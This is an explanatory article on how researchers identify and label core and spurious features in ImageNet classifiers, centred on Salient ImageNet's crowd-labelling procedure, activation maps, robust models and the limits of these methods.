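# Labelling learned features as core or spurious, and comparing how much image classifiers rely on the spurious ones

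## How a classifier's learned features can be seen and named

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the object in it. Engineers build one by showing a neural network many labelled photographs and adjusting its numerical weights until its answers match the labels. This procedure rewards correct answers regardless of how the network reaches them. Ducks spend much of their time on water, so a network can label many duck photographs correctly by recognising ponds.

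A ResNet-50, a common type of network, seems to rely more on the water around drakes (male ducks) than on the birds' heads. It classifies 95.4% of drake photographs correctly, but *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) found that disturbing regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while disturbing regions such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6. The head is a core feature of the class, meaning a visual feature that is part of the object. The water is a spurious feature, one that tends to appear with the object but belongs to the context, which is everything in the image outside the object. Clean accuracy, the share of right answers on unaltered images, cannot distinguish a classifier that detects ducks from one that detects the water around them.

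To sort a network's features into core and spurious, researchers first have to find out which features it has learned and what in an image activates each one.

### From photograph to class scores

The photographs come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes an image classification task with 1,000 object categories, chosen so that none contains another. People labelled the photographs by hand after they were collected from Flickr and other search engines. Each category has about 1,300 training photographs, and each photograph has only one label. A picture of a plate with dinner on it is labelled "plate", but the label doesn't show which part of the picture is the plate.

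ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the image, then slides more filters across the results, through many layers. The last of these layers has 2,048 neurons, each of which produces a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each place in the image. The network then averages each grid into a single number, a step called global average pooling. These 2,048 averages are the neural features, and each is the activation of one neuron in the layer just before the class scores.

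From there the arithmetic is simple. Each class has its own list of weights, one per neural feature, and the score of class $c$ is the weighted sum

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the value of neural feature $k$ and $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that class $c$ gives to it. (Networks usually add a constant for each class as well, which makes little difference.) The class with the highest score is the prediction. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, accordingly describe a deep network as a linear classifier that acts on features it has learned.

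This makes the neural features a good place to look for spurious ones. Anything in the photograph that affects the prediction has to do so through these 2,048 numbers, so if water counts towards "drake", some neuron or combination of neurons must respond to water and carry weight for that class. But the neurons are identified only by index numbers. In the network from which Singla and Feizi took their features, neuron 925 ranks among the most important for black swan, red-breasted merganser and hippopotamus. It presumably responds to water, but a person has to look at pictures to find out.

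### Activation maps and feature attacks

The obvious first step is to collect the photographs that produce a neuron's highest values and look for what they have in common. Often they share several things, which makes it hard to tell which one the neuron responds to. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) shows a set of top photographs that all contain sky, water and ground, and the neuron could be responding to any of the three.

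An activation map settles many such cases. Pooling discards the location of a response, so the map uses the neuron's grid of values from before the averaging. Singla and Feizi rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. The result is a soft mask, with values near 1 where the neuron responds most and near 0 where it responds least. Laying the mask over the photograph in colour, with red for high values, produces a heatmap. In the example with sky, water and ground, the red falls on the ground.

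The technique descends from class activation mapping, introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015). That method makes a map for a whole class instead of one neuron. It multiplies each neuron's grid by that neuron's weight for the class and adds up the results. Since the class score is a weighted sum of pooled grids, each value in the combined map is that location's contribution to the score, and the values add up to the score apart from a constant. Zhou and colleagues tested whether such maps find objects by drawing boxes around the bright regions. A network trained without boxes located objects with a top-5 error of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, and 26.7% for GoogLeNet, a better network also trained with boxes. So the maps carry information about an object's location, but they can't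 replace an outline of it.

The maps have two limits that matter when researchers use them to decide which pixels to disturb. First, the underlying grid is coarse. Zhou and colleagues blamed the original GoogLeNet's poor localisation on its grid of only 7 by 7 cells, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their masks overlap with the intended visual feature but do not always cover all of it. Second, the rescaling removes information about how strongly the neuron responds. A map has bright regions even in a photograph where the neuron barely responds, so it is reliable mainly in photographs where the neuron's overall value is high.

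Sometimes the heatmap is ambiguous. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, a cougar is behind wires and the red region covers both. The feature attack helps in these cases by exaggerating whatever the neuron responds to. It starts from the photograph, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's value, makes those changes, and repeats. Singla and Feizi run 25 steps and cap the total change. In the altered photograph the wires stand out and the cougar does not, so the neuron responds to wires. Singla, Nushi and colleagues had a similar case with monkeys, in which the heatmaps fell on the body in one photograph, the tail in another and the face in a third. The feature attack amplified the limbs and tail.

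### Why robust models are easier to read

Feature attacks work poorly on standard networks. When Engstrom and colleagues tried them, they could easily raise a neuron's value, but the resulting images tended to look meaningless, often much like the starting image. They also demonstrated the underlying problem by taking two unrelated photographs and altering the first until its neural features nearly matched those of the second. To a human eye, the altered photograph had hardly changed. This should not be possible if a standard network's neural features encoded things like heads and water the way people recognise them.

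The remedy is adversarial training. Ordinary training picks weights that make the average error on the training photographs small. Adversarial training lets an opponent tamper with each photograph first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\ell$ the error. The inner maximum finds the alteration $\delta$ that increases the error most within a budget $\varepsilon$, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The budget limits the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A network trained this way is called a robust model. Singla and Feizi used one trained with a budget of 3. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a change of less than 1% of the brightness range at each pixel.

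Engineers developed adversarial training as a defence against deliberate tampering. When Engstrom and colleagues ran feature attacks on models trained this way, known as robust models, the attacks produced recognisable things such as stripes or red limbs. The same neuron produced the same thing whether they began from a photograph or from random noise. Altering one photograph to match the features of another also made it resemble the other, which need not happen with a standard model. Their explanation is that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so training a network to ignore them too pushes it towards the kinds of features that people use. This is plausible and the pictures are striking, but they are most of the evidence. The main results also come from a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes, although they report nearly identical results on the full set.

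Singla, Nushi and colleagues tested the readability of robust neurons on a larger scale. They showed crowd workers 1,200 visualisations from a robust ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet, each with top-activating photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks, and collected 5,971 answers. For more than 800 features, workers on average rated both the ease of describing the feature and their own confidence above the midpoint of a five-point scale. Workers found the heatmap most useful in 43% of answers, the feature attack in 18%, and the two together in 32%. These results are self-ratings. Every visualisation also came from a robust model, so the comparison with standard networks still depends mainly on the images from Engstrom and colleagues.

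In the same project, 14 machine learning practitioners each examined two groups of images, and four of them could not describe the features in one of their groups. In some cases this was because one neuron responded to two or more things, such as sky and wires, so no single name would be right for it, however it was visualised.

Robust models have more readable features but are less accurate on clean images, and most networks in use are standard ones. Researchers therefore use a robust model's features to study standard models. Singla, Nushi and colleagues point out that these features can be treated as attributes of the photographs, whether or not the network under study represents them. In the drake example, a robust ResNet-50 supplied the maps of the water and the head, while the accuracy losses were measured on a standard ResNet-50. One set of maps can be used to test any number of models,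 but if a standard model depends on a pattern for which the robust model has no readable neuron, the maps will miss it.

### The kinds of model to be compared

The models researchers have tested this way differ in both architecture and training, and these two differences are easy to confuse.

The main alternative to the convolutional network is the vision transformer, or ViT. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into small square patches and processed them as a sequence. A mechanism called attention combines information from patches anywhere in the image, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. ViTs have fewer built-in assumptions about images and compensate with more training data. In the comparison by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, the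 ViTs had trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, while a variant called DeiT had trained on only the 1,000-class set, with heavy artificial alteration of the images. A difference between a ViT and a ResNet may therefore come from the data. Comparing DeiT with a ResNet is fairer, but the altered training images could also cause a difference.

The supervised training described so far uses labelled photographs and penalizes wrong answers. Self-supervised training uses no labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered views of each photograph and adjusts the network so that the two views get similar encodings and views of different photographs get dissimilar ones. MoCo-v3 uses the same contrast but produces one of the two encodings with a slowly updated copy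 of the network. DINO also uses a slowly updated copy, but it trains the network to reproduce the copy's output on a different view of the same photograph, without comparing it with other photographs. None of these objectives distinguishes an object from its surroundings, so if both views of a drake include water, the water helps the network match them.

A self-supervised network produces encodings but no class scores, so researchers usually add a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's features using labelled photographs. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) describes the common version, a logistic regression on the image encodings. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier on SimCLR features, matching a supervised ResNet-50. A probe's mistakes can come from the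 frozen network, which determines which features are available, or from the probe's own training, which determines how much weight each feature gets. For example, a probe may rely on water to classify a bird because the network's features for the bird are poor, or because water predicted the label well in the probe's training photographs.

Image-text training replaces labels with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million images with accompanying text collected from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, either a ResNet or a ViT, and a text encoder. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ texts and adjusts both encoders to make the encodings of the $N$ true pairs more similar and those of the $N^2 - N$ false pairs less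 similar.

This permits zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled photographs. Researchers write a caption for each class, using a template such as "a photo of a {class name}", which *CLIP-Lite* (2021) took over from CLIP, and encode the captions. They assign each photograph to the class whose caption encoding is most similar to the photograph's. This is again a linear classifier on image features, whose weights come from the text encoder. Radford and colleagues matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Researchers can also fit a linear probe to CLIP's image encoder, so "CLIP" in a table of results may refer to either the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe.

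### What background swaps leave open

Researchers have also shown that context matters without using these methods. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, grouped them into nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses a similar test, placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or noise backgrounds as controls.

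A background swap changes everything behind the object at once. If researchers remove the pond behind a drake, the water, reeds and reflections disappear together, so a fall in accuracy does not show which of them the network was using. Context can also lie outside the background. The fingers under a band aid touch it and may be cut out with it, in which case the test moves them to every new background as if they were part of the object. To find out that fingers in particular affect the score for "band aid", researchers need a neuron that responds to fingers, a map of where it responds, and somebody to judge that fingers are not part of a band aid.

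## What makes a feature core or spurious

Most people would agree that fingers are not part of a band aid. To make such judgements for hundreds of classes, Singla and Feizi needed a rule that crowd workers could apply to any object. Their working definition uses the earlier distinction between a drake's head and the water around it, and adds the condition that a core feature must always be part of the object.

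The same paper also gives an either-or version, in which every feature that isn't core is spurious. The two versions differ on features that only some members of a class have, such as the handle of a cup. Taken literally, the either-or version makes the handle spurious because some cups lack one. The working definition gives it no label, because a handle isn't always part of a cup but is part of any cup that has one. This difference matters little in practice, because the label depends almost entirely on whether people regard the feature as part of the object. Singla and Feizi asked workers only whether a feature belonged to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. Workers saw only features that contribute strongly to the class's score, so they didn't have to judge whether a feature tends to appear with the object.

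### Why "removable" does not mean spurious

Singla and Feizi first tried a different rule. They told workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change the object's label. Workers labelled limbs as spurious for the class dog, since people can still recognise a dog without them.

The workers had applied the rule correctly. Most objects have several parts that identify them, so removing any single part usually leaves enough to recognise the object. The same reasoning would make the dog's tail, ears and fur each spurious. Singla and Feizi therefore switched to asking whether a feature is part of the object, which makes limbs core.

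A drawback of this is that a core feature may not be useful for recognition. All dogs have limbs, but limbs do little to distinguish a German short-haired pointer from the other breeds that ImageNet treats as separate classes. A classifier could therefore rely entirely on core features and still be inaccurate.

Singla and Feizi also offer a formal definition. Let $L$ be the label, $C$ the core features and $S$ the spurious features. Their graphical model, a diagram of which variables depend on which, implies that

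$$P(L \mid C, S) = P(L \mid C)$$

Once the core features are known, the spurious features provide no further information about the label. A photograph with water is more likely to show a drake than one without. But among photographs that show the same head, bill and plumage, the water should make no difference to the label. Singla and Feizi connect this to Reichenbach's common cause principle. Under that principle, if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they share a cause, and the correlation disappears once that cause is held fixed. Their model, in which the core features determine both the label and the spurious feature, comes from Khani and Liang's *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020).

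Singla and Feizi admit that this definition is incomplete, because in practice there may be confounding factors that the model omits. For example, whether water appears in a photograph of a duck depends on the habits of ducks and where the photographer stands, not on the duck's head.

The formal definition also fails to distinguish the dog's limbs from the pond behind the drake. Given a clear view of a dog's head and body, the limbs provide no further information about whether it is a dog, so they satisfy the same equation as the pond. Someone has to decide which features belong in $C$ before applying the equation, and the workers were hired to make that decision. Singla and Feizi say their crowd studies did not need the formal definition.

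### Spurious features are not just background

Singla and Feizi's instructions to workers give examples of spurious features, including background such as the greenery behind a grasshopper and the water behind an albatross. The instructions also say that a baby is not part of a bassinet, legs are not part of a maillot (a dancer's costume) and flowers are not part of a groom, although these things touch the object or sit inside it. The keys around a space bar are also separate from it, although they belong to the same keyboard. Graffiti on a freight car is spurious too, although it lies within the car's outline.

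Such features can matter to a classifier as much as backgrounds do. The band aid class has at least two spurious features, and adding noise to the region of either one lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 41 percentage points. Adding noise to the water in images of drakes lowered its accuracy by about as much.

Background can also be core. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows a neuron that probably responds to mountains. It is spurious for alpine ibex (a wild goat), marmot and ski, because mountains are not part of any of these, but it is core for volcano, valley and a class for mountains themselves. Whether "mountain" is a spurious feature therefore depends on the class, so the labels in Salient ImageNet apply to pairs of a class and a feature.

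This also explains why a network can easily learn to use a spurious feature. It needs a mountain detector to recognise volcanoes, and the same detector helps it recognise ibexes. Deleting the neuron would make the network worse at recognising volcanoes, so any repair has to change the neuron's weight for the ibex class.

A neuron's label might also change between classes because the neuron responds to different things in each. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, point out that a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, and that some neurons are core for one class and spurious for another even though the photographs look quite different. This doesn't seem to explain the mountain example, since the same kind of scenery appears in all six classes.

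### Spurious features can help or harm

The formal definition assumes that the core features are fully known, but a photograph may show only some of them. In one example from Singla and colleagues, most of a matchstick lies outside the frame. The network's core features for the class activate weakly, but the spurious feature for the flame activates strongly, and the network correctly predicts "matchstick". Another photograph shows a fireboat, but the network responds to what seems to be a cloudy sky, a spurious feature of the class airship, and predicts "airship".

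The matchstick may not be unusual. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports a negative correlation in ImageNet between the size and location of core features and the strength of spurious cues in the background. Small objects tend to appear with strong background cues, so a classifier that ignored context would lose the most on photographs where the object is hardest to see.

To find out whether help or harm is more common, Singla and colleagues analysed the errors of the robust ResNet-50 that supplies the neural features. They added no noise to the photographs. For each class, they took the photographs that the network correctly assigned to it and the photographs of other things that the network wrongly assigned to it. They then averaged the values of the class's core features in each group and calculated the relative difference:

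$$\frac{\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{c}_{\text{right}}}{\max(\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}},\, \bar{c}_{\text{right}})}$$

A positive result means the core features responded more strongly in the photographs outside the class. The same calculation was repeated for the spurious features.

The analysis covered the 324 classes with at least one feature of each kind. In 84 of them, the wrongly assigned photographs had stronger spurious features and weaker core features than the genuine ones, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so the spurious features helped to correct the errors. In the other 223 classes the two differences were not in opposite directions, and the analysis can't show which kind of feature was responsible.

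Harm was therefore more common in 84 of 101 classes, or 83% (the paper gives 85%). I would not rely much on the exact ratio.

The comparison uses class averages from a single robust network. The genuine photographs are also unusual, because the test set favours those that strongly activate the features of their own class. Still, the analysis shows that spurious features can work in either direction, and Singla and colleagues warn that removing them completely may have unintended consequences.

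### Harmful spurious features

Neuhaus and colleagues use a narrower definition. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but can also appear without it, as a bird feeder does with hummingbirds. A correlated feature is spurious if a classifier uses it as evidence for the class. A spurious feature is harmful if it alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class when no such object is in the photograph.

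Unlike Singla and Feizi's definition, which depends on facts such as whether fingers are part of a band aid, this one depends on the classifier. A bird feeder is a harmful spurious feature or not depending on what a particular classifier predicts for an image of a feeder without a bird. Neuhaus and colleagues checked this with real photographs that show the feature but not the object.

They describe two ways in which the harm arises:

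- In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier stretches a class to cover things outside it. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and classifiers label empty feeders as hummingbirds. Ordinary test accuracy need not reveal this, since the test set may contain no empty feeders.
- With a *spurious shared feature*, two classes have the feature in common but one has more training photographs of it. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains as fireboats.

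A feature can do both. Some classifiers label photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although bee is an ImageNet class too.

Using the stricter test, Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 spurious features in 233 classes, compared with 630 in 357 classes for Salient ImageNet. They also used a different robust model and inspected ten combinations of neurons per class instead of five single neurons, so the counts do not show how many of the 630 are harmful.

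A feature can help in one photograph and hurt in another. If a flame alone is enough to trigger "matchstick", the classifier will correctly label a photograph whose match is out of frame, but it will also mislabel a photograph of a candle. Whether the correct label is worth having depends on whether the classifier is meant to guess the photograph's label or to report an object visible in it. Neuhaus and colleagues note that the object is often not visible in the cropped test photographs for balance beam and puck, and they consider losing correct answers of this kind a rather positive effect. Singla and colleagues, by contrast, treat the flame as legitimate evidence.

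### Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Earlier work gave two reasons why accuracy might fall when engineers remove a spurious feature. The core features may be too noisy or limited to determine the label, as with the matchstick, or the removal may damage the core features too. Khani and Liang showed that accuracy can fall even when neither reason applies.

Their simplest example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$. The spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number. Since $s is calculated from the core features, it adds no information to them, as the graphical model requires. The predictor is trained on one example, with $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

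Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0, because it has never seen $z_2$ vary. The sum of squares is 4. With $s$ available, it can give $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, for a sum of only 2. Substituting the formula for $s$ turns its prediction into

$$\hat{y} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2. The model without $s$ uses 0 and the model with $s$ uses $\alpha$, so the spurious feature helps when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4 and hurts when $\alpha$ is negative. In effect, the spurious feature supplies an estimate of the weight on a core feature that the training data did not cover.

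Khani and Liang found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, but the effect varied greatly between groups:

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
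|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

The groups that gained accuracy were those in which earrings suggested the wrong answer. Removing the feature also made the network more robust to changes in it. When Khani and Liang counted a prediction as correct only if it stayed correct for every value of the earrings feature, the network that used the feature scored 66.7%, while the network without it stayed at 82.5%.

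They also showed that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. In an example with two spurious features, the model gives each a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. Similarly, when an ImageNet class has several spurious features, reducing a model's reliance on one may make it rely more on another.

The size of these effects may not carry over to ImageNet. The celebrity network had only 1,000 labelled training examples, and in a separate experiment with handwritten digits, the advantage of keeping the spurious feature shrank as the training data grew.

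### Classes where the definitions are hard to apply

The working definition is easiest to apply to compact things with clear edges, such as ducks, and harder to apply to places. A patio is a paved area beside a house, so its table and chairs are not strictly part of it and are spurious under the definition. Yet the furniture largely distinguishes a patio from any other paved yard, and someone who thinks of a patio as a place for sitting outside could reasonably call it core.

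Lakeshore is a harder case still, because a shore is by definition land that borders water. If the water were spurious, an ideal classifier would have to recognise a lakeshore from the ground alone. Yet Singla and Feizi's workers labelled one neuron as spurious for both the lakeshore and dock classes. The shared feature may well be water, though it could also be the sky or the far bank.

A seat belt raises a similar problem. When someone is wearing it, the visible object is a strap across a chest, and people can tell it is a seat belt from the chest and the car seat. These are not parts of the belt, so they are spurious under the definition. Similarly, a space bar is a long key that people recognise by its position below the other keys. The identity of these objects depends partly on their relation to other things, which a definition based on parts does not account for.

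A feature's name can also leave unclear whether the feature is core or spurious. *SpurLens* (2025) used the language model GPT-4 to propose spurious features for 100 ImageNet classes, then tested them on five models that process both images and text. For great white shark, the feature with the largest effect on three of the models was "fish". The word could refer to other fish nearby, which would be context, or to the shark, which is itself a fish.

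The notion of a harmful spurious feature avoids some of these disputes. If a classifier labels a photograph of garden chairs on a lawn "patio", it is wrong whether or not chairs are part of a patio. People only have to agree that the photograph shows no patio. That is usually easier, although they could still disagree about a photograph taken from a boat on a lake, with a thin line of land on the horizon.

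## How Salient ImageNet labels features

Singla and Feizi ask workers to label neurons, because paying people to mark the core and spurious parts of each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs would be very expensive. For each neuron, workers look at five photographs that strongly activate it and decide whether it responds to a part of the object. Their answer then applies to many other photographs of the same class. The first version of Salient ImageNet needed only 1,160 of these decisions.

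The neurons come from the robust ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neural features. With 1,000 classes, that makes about two million class-feature pairs. This is too many to inspect, so the procedure starts by choosing a few features for each class.

### Choosing five features per class

A feature contributes to a class's score only if the class gives it weight and the feature is active in the photographs. Singla and Feizi take all the training photographs that the robust model assigns to class $c$ and average the value of feature $k$ over them. They then multiply this average, $\bar{r}_k(c)$, by the weight that the class gives to the feature:

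$$IV_{c,k} = w_{c,k}\,\bar{r}_k(c)$$

Singla and Feizi call the result the neural feature importance. A class score is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, so the importances of all 2,048 features add up to the average class score in those photographs, minus the constant. They keep the five features with the highest importance.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the weight alone would not do. Suppose the class drake has three features:

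| Feature | Weight | Mean value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Head | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Snow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Snow has the largest weight but ranks last because few drake photographs contain it. Its mean activation of 0.1 could come from a value of 2.0 in one photograph out of twenty and 0 in the rest. In the snowy photograph it would add 1.8 to the score, three times the average contribution of water. The formula therefore tends to rank features that are active in most photographs of a class above features that are strongly active in only a few.

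The average covers photographs that the model assigns to the class, including a few that it assigns wrongly. Neuhaus and colleagues report that the top five neurons stay the same if the average instead covers the photographs labelled with the class.

### Asking the crowd workers

Singla and Feizi hired workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task covered one class and one feature. One side of the screen illustrated the feature with five photographs, along with their heatmaps and feature attacks. These were the photographs that activated the feature most, among those the robust model assigned to the class. The other side described the class with its names, a broader category, a definition, Wikipedia links and three example photographs.

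Workers then said whether the red region of the heatmaps was on the main object, a separate object or the background. They also had to rate their confidence and give a reason. Singla and Feizi rejected short or generic reasons, and admitted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks and had an approval rate of at least 95%.

Five workers answer each task. The feature is core if at least three choose the main object, and spurious if at least three choose the background or a separate object. Both of these last answers mean that the feature is not part of the main object, so two votes for the background and one for a separate object are enough to make it spurious.

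For a neuron that responds to the legs of a barn spider, all five workers chose the main object, and most of them mentioned the legs in their reasons. The workers seem to have relied mostly on the heatmaps. Their reasons contain "highlighted", the task's word for heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, but "amplified", its word for feature attacks, only 29 times. This fits the instructions, which let workers ignore the feature attacks unless the red region covered several objects.

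Workers earned 10 cents per task, so five answers on each of the 1,160 features cost only about $580. They earned an average of $8 per hour, which implies about 45 seconds per answer. Singla and Feizi also report that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, but that comes to 1,160 answers in total, or one per feature. With five answers per feature, the average should be about 28. They most likely divided the number of tasks, rather than the number of answers, by the number of workers.

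### From five photographs to 65

Singla and Feizi then extend each label to more photographs without further human work. They keep the 65 photographs with the highest values of the feature, the top 5% of the roughly 1,300 training photographs that carry the class label. The feature's activation map in each of these photographs becomes a core mask if the workers labelled the feature as core, and a spurious mask otherwise.

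This works only if the neuron responds to the same thing in the 65th photograph as in the first. To check, Singla and Feizi asked workers to compare heatmaps for the five photographs with the highest neuron values and the five with the lowest among the 65. This comparison is sensible because if a neuron responds to water at high values but to something else at lower ones, the lowest five should show the change. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, or 95%, most workers said that the heatmaps in both groups highlighted the same thing. They did not run the check on core features in this first version.

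The first version covers 232 classes, chosen by how well a standard and a robust ResNet-50 classified them. Singla and Feizi measured how often each network recognised photographs of a class, and how often it was right when it predicted that class. They took the 50 best and 50 worst classes on each measure for each network, then removed duplicates. With five features per class, there are 75,400 masks, but they cover only 52,521 different photographs because many photographs rank in the top 65 for several features.

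### Salient ImageNet-1M

Singla and colleagues extended the procedure to the other 768 classes in 2022 and called the result Salient ImageNet-1M.

| | Salient ImageNet | Salient ImageNet-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Features inspected | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Core features | 1,000 | 4,370 |
| Spurious features | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious feature | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with five spurious features | 3 | 15 |
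| Photographs | 52,521 | 1,281,167 |

The added classes had 468 spurious features. Adding the earlier 160 gives 628, not 630, so either two labels changed between the papers or one of the counts is slightly wrong. The share of spurious features was 13.8% in the original classes and 12.2% in the added ones, so starting with the best and worst classes doesn't seem to have biased the estimated share much.

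Singla and colleagues also ran a harder validation test on all 5,000 features, using the top 260 photographs for each, or about 20% of the class. Workers saw heatmaps for 15 of these photographs, including the five with the lowest feature values, in three groups of five. A feature passed if most workers judged the heatmaps consistent both within each group and between groups.

Overall, 95.26% of features passed. This included 96.48% of core features (4,216 of 4,370) but only 86.83% of spurious ones (547 of 630), so a spurious feature was nearly four times as likely to fail. A likely reason is that most photographs of a class show the object, while only some show the things that accompany it. If only 150 photographs of a class contain a certain kind of flower, a flower neuron's activation maps for the remaining 110 will still have bright regions after rescaling, but those regions won't mark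 flowers.

A feature that fails this test can still be useful for evaluating models, because the evaluation images come only from the top 65. At that depth, 95% of spurious features passed, though this covers only the 160 features of the first version.

The concern is greater for people who use the whole dataset. The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* website offers 6,405,835 masks, exactly five per photograph, so every photograph has a mask for each of its class's five features, even if the feature is barely active. The top 260 photographs for each feature account for about 1.3 million masks, or one in five. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the other masks may be of lower quality and suggest that users can use only the photographs in which each feature is most active.

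### What the procedure improved on

Earlier researchers often began with a list of suspected features and paid people to label photographs for each one, so they missed any feature they hadn't suspected. Two methods published shortly before Salient ImageNet avoided this problem by using the neurons of robust models as feature detectors, but each had a drawback.

Barlow, by Singla, Nushi and colleagues, looks for patterns in a model's errors. It trains a decision tree to separate the photographs the model gets wrong from those it gets right. In their ImageNet examples, the tree makes a single split, on whether one feature from a robust model is above or below some value. If the errors are concentrated on one side of the split, the feature describes a type of failure. The researchers looked for these failures in ImageNet's training photographs because the validation set contains fewer errors.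 Barlow can also analyse standard models, since the robust model only has to supply the features.

Singla and Feizi object that a model can classify images correctly while relying on spurious features. The standard ResNet-50 seems to rely on water to recognize drakes, yet it makes few errors on them. Those errors may be unrelated to the water, so Barlow might find no problem. The importance formula avoids this limitation because it doesn't depend on whether the model's predictions are correct.

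Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, instead made the last layer of a network sparse, so that each class depends on few enough features for a person to inspect. According to Singla and Feizi, this method can analyse failures only in robust models. They also criticise the study for asking workers to say what several photographs had in common without a heatmap to guide them.

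Salient ImageNet adds the heatmaps, but its labels still describe only the robust model's features. They don't show whether another model relies on the same features, so researchers try to find this out by adding noise to the masked regions.

### One network, five neurons

The features that people label for every class all come from the robust ResNet-50, which is not a very good classifier. Neuhaus and colleagues measured its accuracy at 57.9% on ImageNet, while many of the standard models in their comparison exceeded 80%.

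Its ranking also poorly predicts which features other models use. The top-ranked feature is spurious for both bullet train and hippopotamus. When Singla and Feizi added noise to that feature's region, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell by 27.7 percentage points for hippopotamus but by only 1.5 for bullet train.

This matters most when researchers compare different architectures. If a vision transformer relies on some part of the context that the ResNet's masks miss, it will seem to rely on context less than it does. It might also recognise objects by parts that the ResNet's core features don't cover. Noise outside the core masks would then damage those parts, and the transformer would seem to depend on context when it was using the object.

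Inspecting only five neurons per class is another limitation. In the first version of the dataset, Singla and Feizi found at least 19 spurious features at each rank from one to five, and more at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three. They conclude that a thorough analysis may need more than five neurons per class. The 643 classes with no spurious feature identified in Salient ImageNet-1M could therefore have one at rank six or lower.

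The five neurons may also be near-duplicates. Neuhaus and colleagues found that three of the five neurons for badger have the same five top photographs. For the class groom, four neurons respond to almost the same thing, but the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core. The vote was 3 to 2 for three of these neurons and 4 to 1 for the other. When people are this divided, a label can depend on which five workers took the task.

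### What the masks miss

The procedure can only find features that appear in a particular part of an image. Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss non-spatial cues, such as a person's gender or race, because heatmaps and feature attacks may not make them visible. The same is probably true of photographic style. If most photographs of a class were black and white, a classifier could use the lack of colour as evidence, but a heatmap would have no particular region to mark.

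Even when a feature has a location, its mask is as coarse as the activation map. Each cell of ResNet-50's grid covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the mask for a neuron that responds to the water beside a duck can easily spill onto the duck. Singla and colleagues show a spurious mask that highlights the background but also covers much of the core region. Noise added through such a mask would damage the object as well as its context, so they stopped using spurious masks in their noise tests and treated everything outside the core masks as non-core.

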